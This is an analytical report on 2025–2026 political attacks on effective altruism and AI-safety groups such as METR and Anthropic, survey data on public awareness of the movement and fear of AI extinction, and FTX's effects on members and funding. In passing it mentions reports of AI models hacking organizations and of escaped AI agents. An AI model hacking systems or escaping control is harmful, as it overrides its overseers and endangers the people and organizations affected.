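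On 29 October the Stanford Review, a student paper, published the most elaborate accusation. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged a premeditated effort to win support for a slowdown. It relied mainly on an open letter from July, in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode AI, had helped organize the letter. Guidelight's head, Page Hedley, had held an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and had later worked at Longview, which once received money from the FTX Future Fund.

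Hedley joined Longview in 2024, long after that fund had collapsed, so the link to Bankman-Fried is not evidence about him. The rest of the evidence shows that people who knew one another, and shared some donors, organized a letter, which is how most political campaigns begin. To show premeditation, the paper would need evidence of a plan from before the July hack, but its account starts with the hack.

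### The attacks on METR

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of permanent access employees have, and named METR as an example. Within days, several critics argued that METR was too close to Anthropic to check it.

The conservative site The Blaze repeated the *New York Post*'s list of METR's ties and warned readers that the group had "globalist roots" and did not have their interests in mind. It also held against METR that its chief scientist and several of its staff had come from Oxford, which is not alarming in itself.

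Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, made a claim about money that drew nearly five million views. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarizes it without vouching for it. Bass alleged a loop in these steps:

1. Moskovitz's foundation holds shares in Anthropic.
2. The shares help to pay for Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving.
3. Those two organizations support METR, and also journalism that spreads fear of AI.
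4. METR's reviews and the frightening coverage both raise the value of Anthropic's shares.

The stake could be large. *Forbes* put it at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which at the company's May 2026 valuation would be

$$0.008 \times 965 \text{ billion} \approx 7.7 \text{ billion dollars}$$

Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation, with "no personal benefit". Berger said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. METR says it takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company, though the companies give it free use of their models.

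Moskovitz's answer refutes the idea that he is enriching himself. A smaller problem remains, because a foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic can give away more if Anthropic does well. The weakest step in the loop is the last, that METR's reviews raise Anthropic's share price. Bass offered no measurement of their effect, and a report that Anthropic's models had hacked other organizations would seem more likely to lower the price.

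The most persuasive criticism hardly depended on effective altruism. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR had too few staff, had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and was not independent by the standards of accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would usually have to step aside. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a building that housed some of them. Gyges praised METR's candor but thought the disclosure understated the problem.

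In November the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman extended the complaint to the whole field. Twelve evaluation groups had signed a letter asking AI companies to use evaluators who were "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same people recurring on the groups' boards. One METR board member, for instance, had been a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. He also noted that many of the groups had grown with money from effective altruists. Bak-Coleman isn't a neutral observer, because he regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as the claims of cranks, but anyone can check the overlaps he lists.

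### What the officials get right

The administration's complaint about money is reasonable, and Democrats raised it first, but the administration's critics often dismiss it because of its language. In 2023 a senator's aide could have heard the same warning about AI from a RAND scientist, a CSET witness and a fellow in her own office. She might have counted these as three independent opinions, although the same donor was helping to fund all three. They could all have been right, but their agreement would have been weaker evidence than she thought.

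Open Philanthropy published its grants, so most of this money was not secret. But someone dealing with a Horizon fellow had to know that Horizon was worth looking up. Skaggs's remedy was full disclosure of where such people come from, which would have done the movement little harm and left its enemies without a good story.

A fair disclosure rule would also cover the other side. Nvidia was protecting billions of dollars in sales when it blamed doomers for the chip rule. AI investors and executives gave more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI laws. Kremer said that many people who attacked her for taking tainted money were themselves taking money from AI companies. Sacks and Hegseth did not propose rules that would apply to everyone, so they seem to have used the concern about funding more to attack opponents than as a principle.

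The officials are right that slowing only American companies could help Chinese ones. How much it would help depends partly on whether China can buy the best chips. Nvidia used the word "doomer" against a Republican rule meant to limit those purchases, so the label does not reliably identify people who would weaken the United States.

### What set off each attack

These cases are a rough test of whether distancing from effective altruism protects anyone from the accusation. Anthropic's leaders had rejected the label, Humans First had adopted a conservative public image, and METR had a neutral name and documented ties to the movement.

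| Target | Link to effective altruism | Distancing beforehand | What came shortly before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon's fellows, 2023 | Open Philanthropy paid for the program | A neutral name | Congress began writing AI bills |
| Backers of the chip rule, 2025 | None evident for Banks | None needed | The rule threatened Nvidia's sales |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Friends, family, staff and donors | Its president disclaimed the label in 2025 | It refused the Pentagon's terms |
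| Humans First, spring 2026 | Began as a Center for AI Safety project | New leader, conservative identity | It relaunched on the right to campaign for AI rules |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | The same | The same | Amodei called for slower development |
| METR, September 2026 | Staff and donors | A neutral name | Amodei proposed it as an overseer |

Policy best explains when these attacks came. Anthropic's ties to the movement were years old when Hegseth attacked the company, and they had not changed much by September. In both cases Anthropic had just done something the administration strongly opposed. Money was the main issue in 2023, but even then Politico was interested because the fellows might influence bills. None of these attacks began because someone had said "longtermism" or "existential risk".

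The movement's ideas matter more once an attack is under way. Trump's adviser could fill a memo with references to shrimp and digital minds because effective altruists had written about them for years. Without those writings, he would have had to argue with Amodei about AI or find something else strange about Amodei.

These cases are weaker evidence against distancing than they seem, even though disclaiming the label did not prevent an attack in any of them. We cannot observe how the same groups would have fared under the old names. If Daniela Amodei had told WIRED she was a proud effective altruist, Hegseth might have acted sooner, or more Republicans might have backed him. The sample is also biased because it includes only targets of attacks. It would omit a group that dropped the label in 2023 and has had no trouble since, which would be the best evidence for distancing.

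### What became of the targets

Anthropic suffered the most direct losses. It was excluded from federal work, and Hegseth's order threatened its business with every military contractor. Investors still more than doubled its valuation between February and May.

Humans First remained active, and on 18 May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. Other conservatives were still working on the issue after the September campaign. In Shapira's November interview *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the Tea Party movement, described recruiting Republicans and faith leaders through his Alliance for Secure AI. METR had announced $71 million in new funding commitments over about six months, which gave it some protection from political pressure.

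Congress twice refused to stop states from regulating AI, according to Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025), so the administration turned to executive action. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that the attack helped his campaign for Congress.

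Events seem to have changed politicians' views more than insults did. In late 2023 Representative Ted Lieu told Politico he wasn't sure AI posed the earth-shaking threats that campaigners described. In July 2026, two days after news of the OpenAI hack, he introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and said the danger was "no longer theoretical". Anthropic was the second-largest contributor to his campaign committee, as The Stanford Review pointed out, and that may also have influenced him.

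The Trump administration wavered on AI safety. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. By May 2026 a powerful new model had led officials to reconsider, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Its columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. In September Trump was again calling the danger a hoax.

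Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, noted that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, though the hacking incidents could explain that. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that people were now curious about the movement. "We're on an up right now," he said.

The clearest harm to Anthropic was lost access to the president. Months before the September campaign, some of Anthropic's staff asked about arranging a meeting between Amodei and Trump. White House officials advised against it, and one told Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

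## What the public knows about effective altruism and thinks about extinction

Most Americans who saw the Pentagon's slogan against effective altruism in September 2026 had probably never heard of the movement. In a Rethink Priorities survey in early 2025, only 1 to 2% of US adults showed that they knew what it was. Yet in October 2026, a third of adults polled said that AI carried a high risk of human extinction.

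Open Philanthropy paid for the 2024 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism. Both organizations have an interest in the movement's reputation, though the finding of low awareness hardly flatters either of them.

### How 12% becomes 1%

Simply asking people whether they have heard of effective altruism greatly overstates how many have. In early 2025 about 12% of adults would have said yes, but about 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which Rethink Priorities had made up. Few of the people who wrongly said they had heard of effective altruism were lying. The phrase sounded familiar because they knew the words "effective" and "altruism", and people don't like to seem ignorant.

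Rethink Priorities therefore checks the claim in four steps:

1. Respondents pick the terms they have heard of from a list. Most of the terms have nothing to do with the movement, so the list gives no hint of what "effective altruism" means.
2. Those who pick it say whether they have at least a basic understanding of it.
3. Those who say they do write a short explanation.
4. A trained coder reads the explanations and throws out any that people copied from the internet.

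The coder then applies two standards. An explanation meets the "stringent" standard if it clearly refers to a person linked with the movement, a scandal, or a core idea, such as doing the most good possible through donations or a career. It meets the "permissive" standard if it hints at the core ideas. For example, writing that Peter Singer wants people to give to the most cost-effective charities would meet the stringent standard, while "working out what helps the most" might meet only the permissive one. The permissive percentage includes everyone who met the stringent standard.

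In the 2024 survey, 73 of 4,890 people met at least the permissive standard, and 39 of those also met the stringent one, according to a comment by one of the researchers under *Pulse 2024*. If 12% of the sample, or about 590 people, claimed to know the term, only about one in eight of them met even the permissive standard.

The check misclassifies people in both directions. Some fail because they read about effective altruism years ago and have forgotten what it means. Others pass by working out a decent definition from the two words, and some probably looked it up. Rethink Priorities' April 2022 survey, *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, included "gastronomic realism", an obscure term from moral philosophy, in its list. Only 2.8% of the whole sample claimed to know it, but 10.4% of those who met the stringent standard for knowing effective altruism did. Philosophy students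 who knew the term are unlikely to account for a gap that big. Removing everyone who picked it would have lowered the estimates by about a tenth, which hardly matters because the vast majority of people had clearly never heard of the movement.

### Awareness before and after FTX

In April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed, Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 adults and estimated that 6.7% of the population had heard of effective altruism by the permissive standard, and 2.6% by the stringent one. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* describes a smaller check that Rethink Priorities ran in October 2023, the month Bankman-Fried's trial began. Rethink Priorities then started Pulse, a repeated survey of US adults. The report *Pulse* covers the first wave, which ran from July to September 2024. About 5,600 adults took part in the second wave, from February to April 2025.

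| Survey | Permissive | Stringent |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 3% | About 1% |
| Pulse wave 1, July to September 2024 | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| Pulse wave 2, February to April 2025 | 1–2% | Under 1% |

The drop in the table probably comes from differences between the surveys, since it is hard to believe that most of the people who knew about effective altruism forgot it during the largest scandal in its history. In 2022 Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific, a website whose members often take part in academic studies. For Pulse it used panels run by another company, CloudResearch, and screened answers heavily, keeping 4,890 of the 8,034 people who started the first wave. The permissive standard also depends on a coder's judgment of what counts as a hint, which could have become stricter over the years.

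There is no clean comparison of awareness before and after FTX's collapse. The two Pulse waves are comparable with each other, but both came after it. *Pulse 2024* calls the 2024 figures "similar to previous assessments", which overstates the similarity, since one of those assessments was 6.7%. Its main conclusion, that awareness has not reliably risen since the crash, is safer. Even a strict survey would have detected the change if FTX had made effective altruism widely known, but it could easily have missed a rise from 1% to 1.5%.

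Even fewer adults claimed to have heard of longtermism. The share was about 5% in both waves, lower than for the invented term. About 1 or 2% claimed to have heard of MacAskill or Bostrom, roughly the same as for "Jim Spacer", an invented person.

Bankman-Fried was far better known than effective altruism, the movement he gave to. In early 2025, about 20% of adults claimed to have heard of him and 16% claimed to have heard of FTX, both down two or three points from the previous summer. Even if everyone who knew about effective altruism had also heard of him, about nine in ten of the people who had heard of him didn't know about the movement.

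### What people think of the movement

Most people who know about effective altruism like it. In the first Pulse wave, 70% of those who met the permissive standard felt positive and 22% negative, compared with 51% and 38% of those who met the stringent standard. In the second wave, 65 to 70% were positive and 20 to 28% negative, whichever standard Rethink Priorities used. It found no reliable change between the waves.

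One reader concluded from the 2024 figures that the more people know about the movement, the less they like it. A researcher pointed out in reply that the standards measure how sure the coder is that a person has come across the movement at all, not how much the person knows about it. A badly mistaken answer can still meet the stringent standard.

At the end of each survey, people who had not heard of effective altruism read a short definition. It described a philosophy and community that use reasoning and evidence to find the most effective ways of doing good, for example by comparing what charities achieve per dollar. It listed global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI as the main causes. In 2024, 64% of these people reacted positively and 9% negatively. In 2025, the figures were 57% and 7%, with the rest neutral.

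People were reacting to a favorable definition of effective altruism. Few people object to doing good effectively, and the definition leaves out Bankman-Fried and the movement's concern for digital minds and shrimp. The White House adviser who wrote the memo against the movement could have written an equally short definition that most people would dislike. Still, the result shows that the movement's basic idea doesn't repel people when they first hear it, though a critic might have expected it to after years of bad press.

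The decline in positive reactions from 64% to 57% was mostly a shift toward neutral answers, and it was largest among Republicans, older people and people with less education. Positive reactions fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and from 73% to 67% among Democrats. The attacks by Hegseth and the Pentagon did not cause the decline, since they came a year or more later.

### Nine people who mentioned FTX

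The most direct evidence that the scandal hurt the movement's public image comes from the nine respondents in the first Pulse wave who alluded to FTX when they explained what effective altruism was. All nine felt negative about the movement. According to Rethink Priorities, they made up over half of the respondents who knew about effective altruism and disliked it.

This sample is too small to show that FTX is the main reason for disliking effective altruism. If nine people were more than half of the group, the group had at most 17 members. If it had 16, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about three-quarters.

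The coding was also more likely to count people who mentioned FTX. Anyone who connected FTX with effective altruism automatically met the stringent standard, because only someone who had come across the movement could make the connection. A critic who wrote something vague about rich people and charity might have met neither standard and not been counted.

The nine answers also don't show what caused the dislike. Someone who already thought effective altruists were arrogant would naturally mention the movement's most famous fraud when asked what effective altruism was. Rethink Priorities raised this possibility itself. Researchers could rule it out only if they had asked the same people for their opinion before November 2022.

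The second wave allowed a better test, because it doesn't depend on what people chose to mention. Rethink Priorities compared people who had heard of both effective altruism and FTX with people who had heard only of effective altruism. Those who knew about FTX rated the movement lower, averaging 4.4 against 5.6 by the stringent standard and 4.5 against 5.5 by the permissive one. If knowing about FTX made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large in only about one survey in a hundred. The two results aren't independent, though, because the permissive comparison includes everyone in the stringent one.

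The scandal probably did some harm among the few people who knew about both effective altruism and FTX. It is harder to say how much, because people who have heard of FTX probably follow the news more closely and may also have read about the castle, the cult comparisons and the OpenAI board. In June 2023, *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* reviewed several earlier surveys and concluded that the crash had not changed attitudes much overall.

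### How many people fear extinction

The risk is much better known than the people who warn about it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll for ABC and the *Washington Post* in which 33% of adults said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. In a Politico poll published a month earlier, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

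Politico's 63% and ABC's 33% can both be right, because only Politico's figure includes people who think the risk is moderate. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives Politico's breakdown: 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%, close to ABC's figure. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the same pattern.

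| Poll (2026) | What people judged | Strongest answers only | Including the middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% "almost certain" or "significant" | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Their concern that AI could threaten human survival | 38% "very concerned" | 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | The risk of human extinction from AI | 33% "high risk" | Not reported |

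Between a third and two-fifths of Americans chose a strong answer in each poll, and roughly another quarter to a third chose a milder one where the poll offered one. Unlike the others, the Quinnipiac question asks about concern. A person can be very concerned about a disaster she thinks has only a 2% chance of happening, and the expected number of deaths would justify her concern.

Headlines tend to drop these distinctions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* uses "fear" for what many respondents had called a moderate risk. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports little difference between Republicans and Democrats in Politico's figures. That is true of the most extreme answer, which 17% on each side chose, but the three answers in The Blaze's breakdown add up to 72% on the left and 61% on the right. The ABC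 poll shows a wider gap, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk.

ABC's figure is the best of the three for judging how many people hold a strong view, because Ipsos recruits its panel by random sampling. The sample was 2,545 adults, with a margin of error of two points, according to The Pulse of NH's copy of the article. Politico's pollster questioned 2,064 adults online. Since 8% of an online sample claimed to know a made-up phrase, some of the 17% who called the end of humanity almost certain may also have answered without much thought.

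People who see a high risk of extinction don't necessarily consider it their top concern. Extinction came last among the five dangers that ABC reported, far behind AI hacking into secure systems (73%) and the loss of many jobs (65%). In the 2024 Pulse wave, people rated ten causes for importance and put both "AI risk" and "existential risk" in the bottom half, with cancer research and mental health at the top. About 60% said they worried about AI only a little or not at all.

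### Did the scandal move mass opinion?

If hardly anyone knows about effective altruism, a scandal about it can't have changed many minds. The surveys make it possible to put a rough ceiling on the damage. Take the highest figures from early 2025, with 2% of adults aware of the movement and 28% of them negative:

$$0.02 \times 0.28 \approx 0.006$$

That is about 0.6% of adults. Even if FTX was the only reason any of them disliked the movement, it turned about one adult in 180 against it. Even with looser coding, counting all 12% who claimed to know the term and assuming they disliked the movement at the same rate, the share would be only about 3%.

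Public worry about AI also grew while the scandal was in the news. Between April 2023 and the summer of 2024, when Bankman-Fried was convicted and sentenced, the share of adults who worried about AI "a lot" or "nearly all the time" rose from under 8% to 14%, and the share who didn't worry at all fell from 27% to 19%. We would expect this if the public never connected the scandal with AI, but it isn't proof, because millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time, and worry might have grown faster without the scandal.

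A more serious objection is that people can pick up an opinion without knowing where it came from. A reporter who distrusts effective altruists may write more skeptically about extinction, and her readers may become more skeptical without seeing the movement's name. The researcher who answered questions under *Pulse 2024* made a similar point, that the attitudes of elites and the wider public are not completely independent. Surveys of awareness could not detect this kind of influence. But if the effect was strong, it is odd that so many people believed in the danger by late 2026.

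David Sacks said that the movement's donors had paid to frighten the public. Low awareness of the movement doesn't refute him, because people can be persuaded by an advertisement without knowing who bought it. The low awareness found in surveys limits how much the movement's bad name could have harmed public opinion, but it doesn't limit how much the movement's money could have shaped that opinion.

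National averages are also a poor guide to awareness in small, influential groups. In 2022, 11.7% of people with a graduate degree met the permissive standard, compared with 3.7% of those who had only finished high school. *Pulse 2024* suggests that awareness at elite US universities could average over 10%. Congressional aides, technology reporters and foundation staff come disproportionately from such places, and a sample of 5,600 adults contains too few of them to study. The national figure of 1% therefore offers little reassurance to an organization that speaks mostly to these groups.

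### After September 2026

All these awareness figures predate the Trump administration's use of "effective altruism" as an insult. No later survey appears to have been published, so the effect of the September 2026 campaign on awareness is unknown.

The FTX scandal filled the news for months without visibly changing awareness of effective altruism, which is a reason not to expect a big effect from the Pentagon's slogan. But most reports about FTX were about cryptocurrency and missing money, and a reader could follow the whole story without learning the name of the founder's philosophy. The Pentagon's slogan included that name, and it reached Republicans, who knew little about the movement beforehand. In 2022 only 4.3% of Republicans met the permissive standard, compared with 7.2% of Democrats, and Republicans liked the definition least in both Pulse waves. Many of them may now have heard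 of effective altruism for the first time, as something their president opposes.

If so, the next wave of Pulse should find more Republicans who meet the stringent standard, and more of them who view effective altruism negatively. It may also find more people who approve of effective altruism because Trump attacked it. In the ABC poll, two-thirds of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, including half of the Republicans who don't identify with his MAGA movement.

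The evidence is slightly better on whether the campaign made people less afraid of AI. Quinnipiac asked in March 2026 and again in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. The answers hardly changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September. In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. The campaign may have reassured some people while news of escaped AI agents alarmed others. Whether or not it gave "effective altruism" a bad name among voters, it clearly didn't end the country's worries or make most voters trust AI.

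## What FTX did to the movement's members, recruits and donors

National polls include too few effective altruists to show how the scandal affected them. Members of the movement knew of Bankman-Fried long before his arrest, and some had been living on his grants. In December 2022, a month after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asked 1,312 members what they now thought.

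### Satisfaction and trust

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that members rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. Thirty-one percent had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, not counting people at FTX and Alameda. Fifty-eight percent said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organizations, and 55% said the same about the community and its norms. Only 25% had new concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy, and 66% said they had none.

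CEA staff described the overall effect on attitudes as small. One member objected that someone who rates the community 3 out of 10 has probably left and won't answer the survey, so scores fall between about 7 and 9.5, and half a point is a lot. One of the researchers then broke down the scores of the 951 people who had rated their satisfaction before and after FTX's collapse. Satisfaction had fallen for 43% of them, usually by one point, stayed the same for 53% and risen for 4%.

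The "before" scores came from memory, which was unreliable here. A year later, Rethink Priorities asked some of the same people to recall how satisfied they had been just after the collapse. They remembered 6.9 but had reported 7.4 at the time. That error is almost as big as the original 0.54-point drop. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may have been thinking of a slightly later date, when they knew more about the fraud.

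Averages from surveys at the time avoid this problem:

| Survey | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all respondents | 7.16 |
| Late 2022, after FTX failed | 6.95 to 6.99 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

Satisfaction seems to have fallen by a few tenths of a point, stayed low for at least a year, and then mostly recovered. The 2022 figures come from Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, and the lowest figure comes from Moss, Elsey and Sleegers's *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (2024). The lowest figure is the least certain, because only 398 people answered that survey. Some came to it through the movement's online forum, and they were less satisfied than those Rethink Priorities had emailed.

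By then FTX was only one complaint among many. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as a very important one, fewer than the 16% who named the movement's heavy focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism.

### Members who stopped saying "EA"

In December 2022, 38% of members said the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism. A year later, according to Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA at all, but only 6% had stopped permanently and fewer than 3% had stopped donating. These figures probably understate the losses, since people who had left would rarely have taken the survey.

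Nearly a third of members had stopped using the movement's name in conversation, much as Open Philanthropy dropped "longtermist" from the name of its portfolio. This change was spread more evenly between satisfied and dissatisfied members than most others, such as no longer attending events, which were common only among the dissatisfied. One of the researchers pointed out that someone could be "completely on board" with the movement and still think it unwise to advertise it while the press was attacking it. He added that the term might really be tarnished, but that promoting each cause separately had a drawback, because listeners would no longer connect the causes.

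The members who cared most about longtermist causes were the least inclined to distance themselves from effective altruism, even though Bankman-Fried's fund had supported longtermist projects. Rethink Priorities found that they had fewer concerns and more trust in the central organizations, while members who favored causes such as global poverty were more likely to avoid the label and to want the community to change. Longtermists had been more satisfied all along, and someone who works on malaria has more to lose from being associated with a cryptocurrency fraud that never funded her work.

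Rethink Priorities changed how it asked about the label in 2024, so it is hard to say whether members have gone back to using it. That year, 53% of respondents answered above the midpoint of a five-point scale when asked how comfortable they were telling others about their involvement. This is a modest majority, given that respondents were committed enough to fill in a survey about the movement.

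### What members thought had gone wrong

In January 2023 about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously posted a critique of more than 20,000 words. They had written most of it before FTX failed, and thought the collapse had made their case much stronger.

The critics' main complaint was that the movement had become bad at noticing its own mistakes. Its organizations looked for "value-aligned" people, which was supposed to mean people who wanted to do the most good. The critics thought it had come to mean people who accepted a set of views, including utilitarianism, longtermism and a definition of existential risk based on humanity's potential to fill the cosmos with advanced beings. On this view, the vocabulary was already harming the movement from within, because it served as a test of membership and put off people who might have seen what others missed.

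They also blamed the concentration of money. A handful of closely connected funders paid for most of the work, so a researcher who criticized a leading figure might fear that every funder would hear about it. They said the movement welcomed shallow criticism, such as a correction to a cost estimate, but resisted deep criticism, which implies that powerful people are wrong about something fundamental. Their best example was an entry in the movement's own criticism contest that had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entry won no prize, and its author had used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career.

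They wanted the movement to recruit from more disciplines and backgrounds, rely less on rough numerical guesses, and change how it makes decisions and hands out money. They argued that reassurance from funders was not enough to fix a structural problem. If they were right, an organization that changed its name but kept the same few funders and hiring habits would still have the fault that had let FTX happen.

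Readers can't check the experiences of anonymous authors, and not winning a prize doesn't show that nobody listened. The critique also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubted that people who had missed the threat to their own fund could foresee threats to humanity. But FTX's investors missed it too, and spotting fraud is a different skill from judging whether an AI system can be controlled.

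Many members wanted reform. In December 2022, 39% of those surveyed wanted the community to look very different because of the crisis, and 42% did not. A year later, in a survey by Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 46% agreed that it should change more than it already had, and 26% disagreed.

### Students and outside partners

The scandal was much less prominent among students. Rethink Priorities commissioned a campus survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023, when FTX was constantly in the news. Of the 233 students who had come across effective altruism, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had heard of it.

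These questions weren't designed to find out whether the scandal had put anyone off. A student could remember hearing about the movement from a friend in 2021 and still think less of it since the fraud. A member who read the results suggested asking people directly whether they had any concerns about effective altruism. The survey also ended eight months before Bankman-Fried's trial, when more people may have learned of his connection to the movement.

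In May 2023, CEA asked student group organizers how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect so far. But organizers hear only from students who approach them or complain, not from those who see the group's name and stay away.

Outside partners may have reacted more strongly. A staff member at Effective Altruism Netherlands wrote that friendly organizations had told the group they did not want to be seen with it, because the name had become a serious drawback among the people they dealt with, particularly in the United States. The staff member would not name the organizations. This is only one person's account, but surveys of students and the public would not detect this kind of loss.

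### The money that disappeared

Within days of FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of the movement. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, gave financial reasons. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it expected applications from many of the projects that Bankman-Fried's fund had supported, and its own resources had shrunk with the price of Meta's shares. More people were also entering the field and looking for grants. The pause did not cover global health grants, because FTX had mostly funded longtermist work.

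The pause was over by early 2023, after Karnofsky and his colleagues had set a higher standard in three steps:

1. They ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funds had made. For any two grants, they asked which they would make if they could make only one.
2. They worked out how much they could spend each year if the money had to last between 20 and 50 years.
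3. They divided the ranking into tiers and decided how far down the list that budget would let them go.

For the second step, Karnofsky assumed that the money would earn 5% a year after inflation. To use it up in 20 years, Open Philanthropy could then spend this share of its starting capital each year:

$$\frac{0.05}{1-1.05^{-20}} \approx 8\%$$

Over 50 years the share would be about 5.5%.

About 40% of the earlier grants by value clearly met the new standard, and another 30% would have met it under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have qualified, so nearly half of the money Open Philanthropy had given to longtermist work in the previous year and a half would have fallen short. He said that falling short did not make a grant bad, and he expected total longtermist spending to hold steady or rise because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

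If Bankman-Fried had lost his fortune honestly, the same projects would still have needed money, and Open Philanthropy would have had much the same reason to raise its standard for grants. A researcher who lost a grant in 2023 could therefore truthfully blame FTX even if the fraud had not lowered anyone's opinion of her work.

Before FTX failed, a fall in share prices in mid-2022 had already led Open Philanthropy to cut its planned giving to GiveWell's recommended charities that year from $500 million to $350 million. Its giving across all causes still grew, from about $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, and Berger put the annual figure at more than $750 million in his review of 2023. So the movement's largest funder did not cut its overall giving after the scandal, although these totals include global health and farm animals as well as AI.

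People who raised money for CEA and related charities said in mid-2023 that most smaller donors had carried on as before. A couple of significant donors, they said, had become more cautious about funding the movement's growth because of FTX, while a few others had deliberately given more to fill the gap. They thought FTX had hardly hurt appeals for particular causes but had mildly to moderately hurt appeals for the movement itself. These are anecdotes from people with a reason to play down the damage, but they fit the idea that the stigma attached more to the movement's name than to its causes.

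### Donors who worried about reputation

In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and the possible moral status of digital minds. This was the clearest case of a donor withdrawing partly over reputation, though the work made up less than 5% of the foundation's annual grants. Good Ventures said that working on so many subjects had stretched it "too thin" and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

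Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation on the Effective Altruism Forum. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to avoid work that might harm their public reputation or that seemed "weird". Moskovitz called this "basically right", but said that such work harmed the movement's brand as well as the two of them. He said that research on digital minds, for example, encouraged people to think that AI would become dangerous only if it became conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

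He later withdrew the phrase "basically right", saying readers had misunderstood it. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description because controversial grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than his money. He was also unconvinced by some of the causes, and preferred that someone who believed in insect welfare take charge of it. Reputation was one of his reasons, but he did not say it was the main one.

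The loss of FTX's money made Moskovitz's reputation matter more to the whole field. Moskovitz wrote that while Bankman-Fried was giving, it had felt as though the movement would soon have several large donors. Afterward he was nearly the only one again, and critics held him responsible for almost everything the movement did. Having a second big donor had not protected him, since outsiders now saw him as another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview.

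But he had other reasons to be wary. He said people in San Francisco reviled him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, although he had never voted for Boudin. His foundation had made a grant in 2019 to a group that backed Boudin years later. The experience also convinced him that giving through an intermediary wouldn't help, because the public would still blame the original donor.

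Habryka thinks the effect on Open Philanthropy was much greater. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarizes Habryka's claim that Moskovitz became more worried about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely constrained Open Philanthropy. Habryka was not a neutral judge, because he had lost funding from Open Philanthropy, but he had also dealt with its staff for years.

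The withdrawal was a poor defense against the criticism the movement was getting. One forum member pointed out that most of the bad press had been about FTX and AI risk, and Good Ventures kept funding AI safety. Moskovitz answered that there would still be plenty of negative attention, but he preferred to give critics less to work with. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a forum discussion, describes how Rethink Priorities lost support for much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, agreed to keep the insect research going through 2026.

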